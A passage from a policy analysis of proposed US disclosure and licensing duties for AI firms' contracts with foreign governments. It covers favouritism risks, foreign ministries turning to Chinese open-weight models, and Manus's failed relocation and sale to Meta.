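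OpenAI's list of cyber-defence partners makes it harder to argue that naming a government is dangerous in itself. Disclosing contracts with intelligence agencies is more difficult, but a firm could publish the number of contracts it has left out of its public disclosures for each country and name the agencies to congressional committees in closed session.

The register would also add the least information where governments are open about their contracts. European procurement notices would often make a German contract public anyway, but the register might be the only official source of information about a contract with an authoritarian ministry.

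Industry can also object that the rule would apply to so few companies that combined figures would hide little, since a competitor could subtract its own sales and guess the rest. The European Commission gives a similar reason for publishing so little about surveillance exports. Delaying disclosure by six months would protect prices during negotiations but would remove the chance to object before delivery.

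Regulators could examine each government deal properly because there are few of them, provided that the rule exempted ordinary accounts worth a few thousand dollars. OpenAI's first target for its countries programme was ten projects. If six firms each signed ten such deals a year, officials would have 60 to review, compared with the tens of thousands of licence applications BIS already handles annually.

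When a rule covers only a few companies, it is easier to write it to suit some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both support regulation in areas where they already have policies. OpenAI backs legislation on high-risk military uses, and Anthropic wants strong export controls on authoritarian countries. In these statements, neither company calls for a public list of its own government contracts.

### Favouritism and the fear of being cut off

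Every licence gives an official the power to help one company and delay another. The World Liberty investment shows why this worries people. Informal controls can be abused in the same way. National Law Review noted reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had accepted the government's right to approve certain customers, although no published rule required this.

A statute could limit favouritism by setting out the grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and treating an application as approved if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval is risky for a dangerous model, so the deadline would have to leave time for proper tests. None of these measures would stop a president from pressing officials to approve a favoured deal, but sending the file to senior members of both parties would at least let the president's opponents find out about it. The public register is least open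 to favouritism because nobody in government decides what goes ahead.

Foreign governments worry instead about losing access. After the June shutdown, they know that Washington can cut off a model overnight, and they could see a licensing statute as another way to do it. According to Mondaq, company-specific letters make the rules more volatile and prone to sudden reversal, which leaves foreign businesses unsure whether to rely on American AI at all. A statute that set out procedures and gave approvals for a fixed term would be an improvement, but only if Congress also restricted the use of letters, since foreign ministries would otherwise face both the statute and the letters.

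Close allies could also be exempt from the licence but have their contracts listed on the register. A Canadian ministry would then avoid the delay, and Canadians could still see what it had bought. The choice of allies would be political. The UAE is now in the same BIS country group as Germany, so an exemption based on that group would also exempt the deal in the example.

Partner governments want different things from American firms. OpenAI says they often ask for sovereign AI "they can build with us", meaning a system they can shape without training one from scratch. Qatar's fund sees large language models as an infrastructure layer, like cloud or mobile networks, a person familiar with its investment told Semafor. The UAE hopes AI will help it diversify its economy away from oil, and CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists the abundant energy and rapid construction the country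 can offer in return. Developing independent technology is increasingly a priority in Europe, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*.

Some governments also want to keep their systems hidden from whoever hosts them. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM. Gulf states have shown interest in similar "digital embassies". A government that values this kind of privacy would dislike a rule that sent American officials a description of its ministry's AI system. The regulator could ask for the firm's security plan and training methods without asking for the ministry's files, but the ministry would have to trust the regulator not to ask for more.

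### Chinese models as a substitute

A ministry that finds American terms too intrusive can download a Chinese model instead. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. That same month, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Because the leaderboard measures only coding, this result alone does not show that the overall gap had closed.

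Use of Chinese models has grown faster than their reputation among Western governments might suggest. National Law Review put their share of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, at about 61% in mid-2026. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads and was the basis for about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These figures mostly reflect developers who choose their own tools. They exclude firms and ministries that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't measure the share of government work that runs on Chinese models.

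Singapore's SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, moved to Qwen, a Chinese base model, and the UAE's K2 Think is also built on Qwen. But more than a third of the national projects that start from downloadable models use American ones. A ministry can therefore avoid the four duties without using a Chinese model, because using published American weights requires no contract with their developer.

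How much this weakens a duty depends on what the duty is meant to prevent. A model from eight months ago is good enough to read intercepted messages or sort the files of dissidents, so a licence for frontier models would barely slow a security service that has competent engineers. The case for licensing is much stronger when a model could be used to discover new ways to attack software, because a few months' lead may be enough to cause serious damage before defenders catch up.

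Delay would also make American models less attractive to foreign governments. If Chinese developers are six months behind and a licence takes 90 days, the American model will have lost half its lead by the time the ministry receives it. Some ministries would decide that the remaining three months did not justify the paperwork. A 30-day notice would use up one month of the lead, and the register would use up none.

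A government that downloads Chinese weights does not get everything in the Gulf deal, such as a team of American engineers, shares in a frontier firm or a place in that firm's next data-centre project. OpenAI described the UAE's investment in American Stargate sites as part of the same partnership as the data centre in Abu Dhabi. Governments that want this wider relationship have a reason to accept some disclosure. Those that want only a capable model without scrutiny will be the first to leave, and a duty can do little to stop them while capable weights are free.

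### Manus and the limits of moving abroad

An AI firm could also try to escape a duty by moving to another country. Manus, which makes AI agents for tasks such as market research, tried to escape Chinese rules in a similar way. It moved its operations from China to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese staff and closed its services in China. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

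*Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reported that Beijing investigated whether the deal broke China's laws on export control and technology transfer. But when Chinese officials prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026, they used a different power. The office that reviews the security of foreign investment ordered the parties to reverse the purchase, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the state-run Global Times. The case therefore does not establish how far China's technology-export rules reach.

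The companies complied, and by June Meta had ended its operational and data-sharing links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early investors would pay $2 billion for Manus, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 12 August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought the company back.

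Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reported that the company raised more than $500 million in October, at a valuation that press reports put at $4 billion, twice Meta's price. By then Manus was also hiring a team to develop products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. The company had moved to Singapore to make the sale easier, and it has kept its base there even though the sale failed.

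Beijing could pressure Manus in ways that Washington would struggle to copy. Chinese authorities reportedly stopped two of the company's founders from leaving the country, although both later appeared at a product launch in Singapore. An American court would be unlikely to let officials bar executives from leaving over a sale the officials disliked. Manus was also small enough to relocate quickly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on American investors, thousands of staff and computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars.

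US export law applies more to products than to companies. If a firm moved to Abu Dhabi with its existing weights, they would still be of US origin, and the firm would need permission to pass them to a local ministry if a licence requirement applied. Models it later trained abroad would be harder to control, because their weights might not be of US origin and BIS has repealed its provision on foreign-made weights. To cover those models, Congress would have to restore something like that provision or make the new duties a condition of buying the chips.
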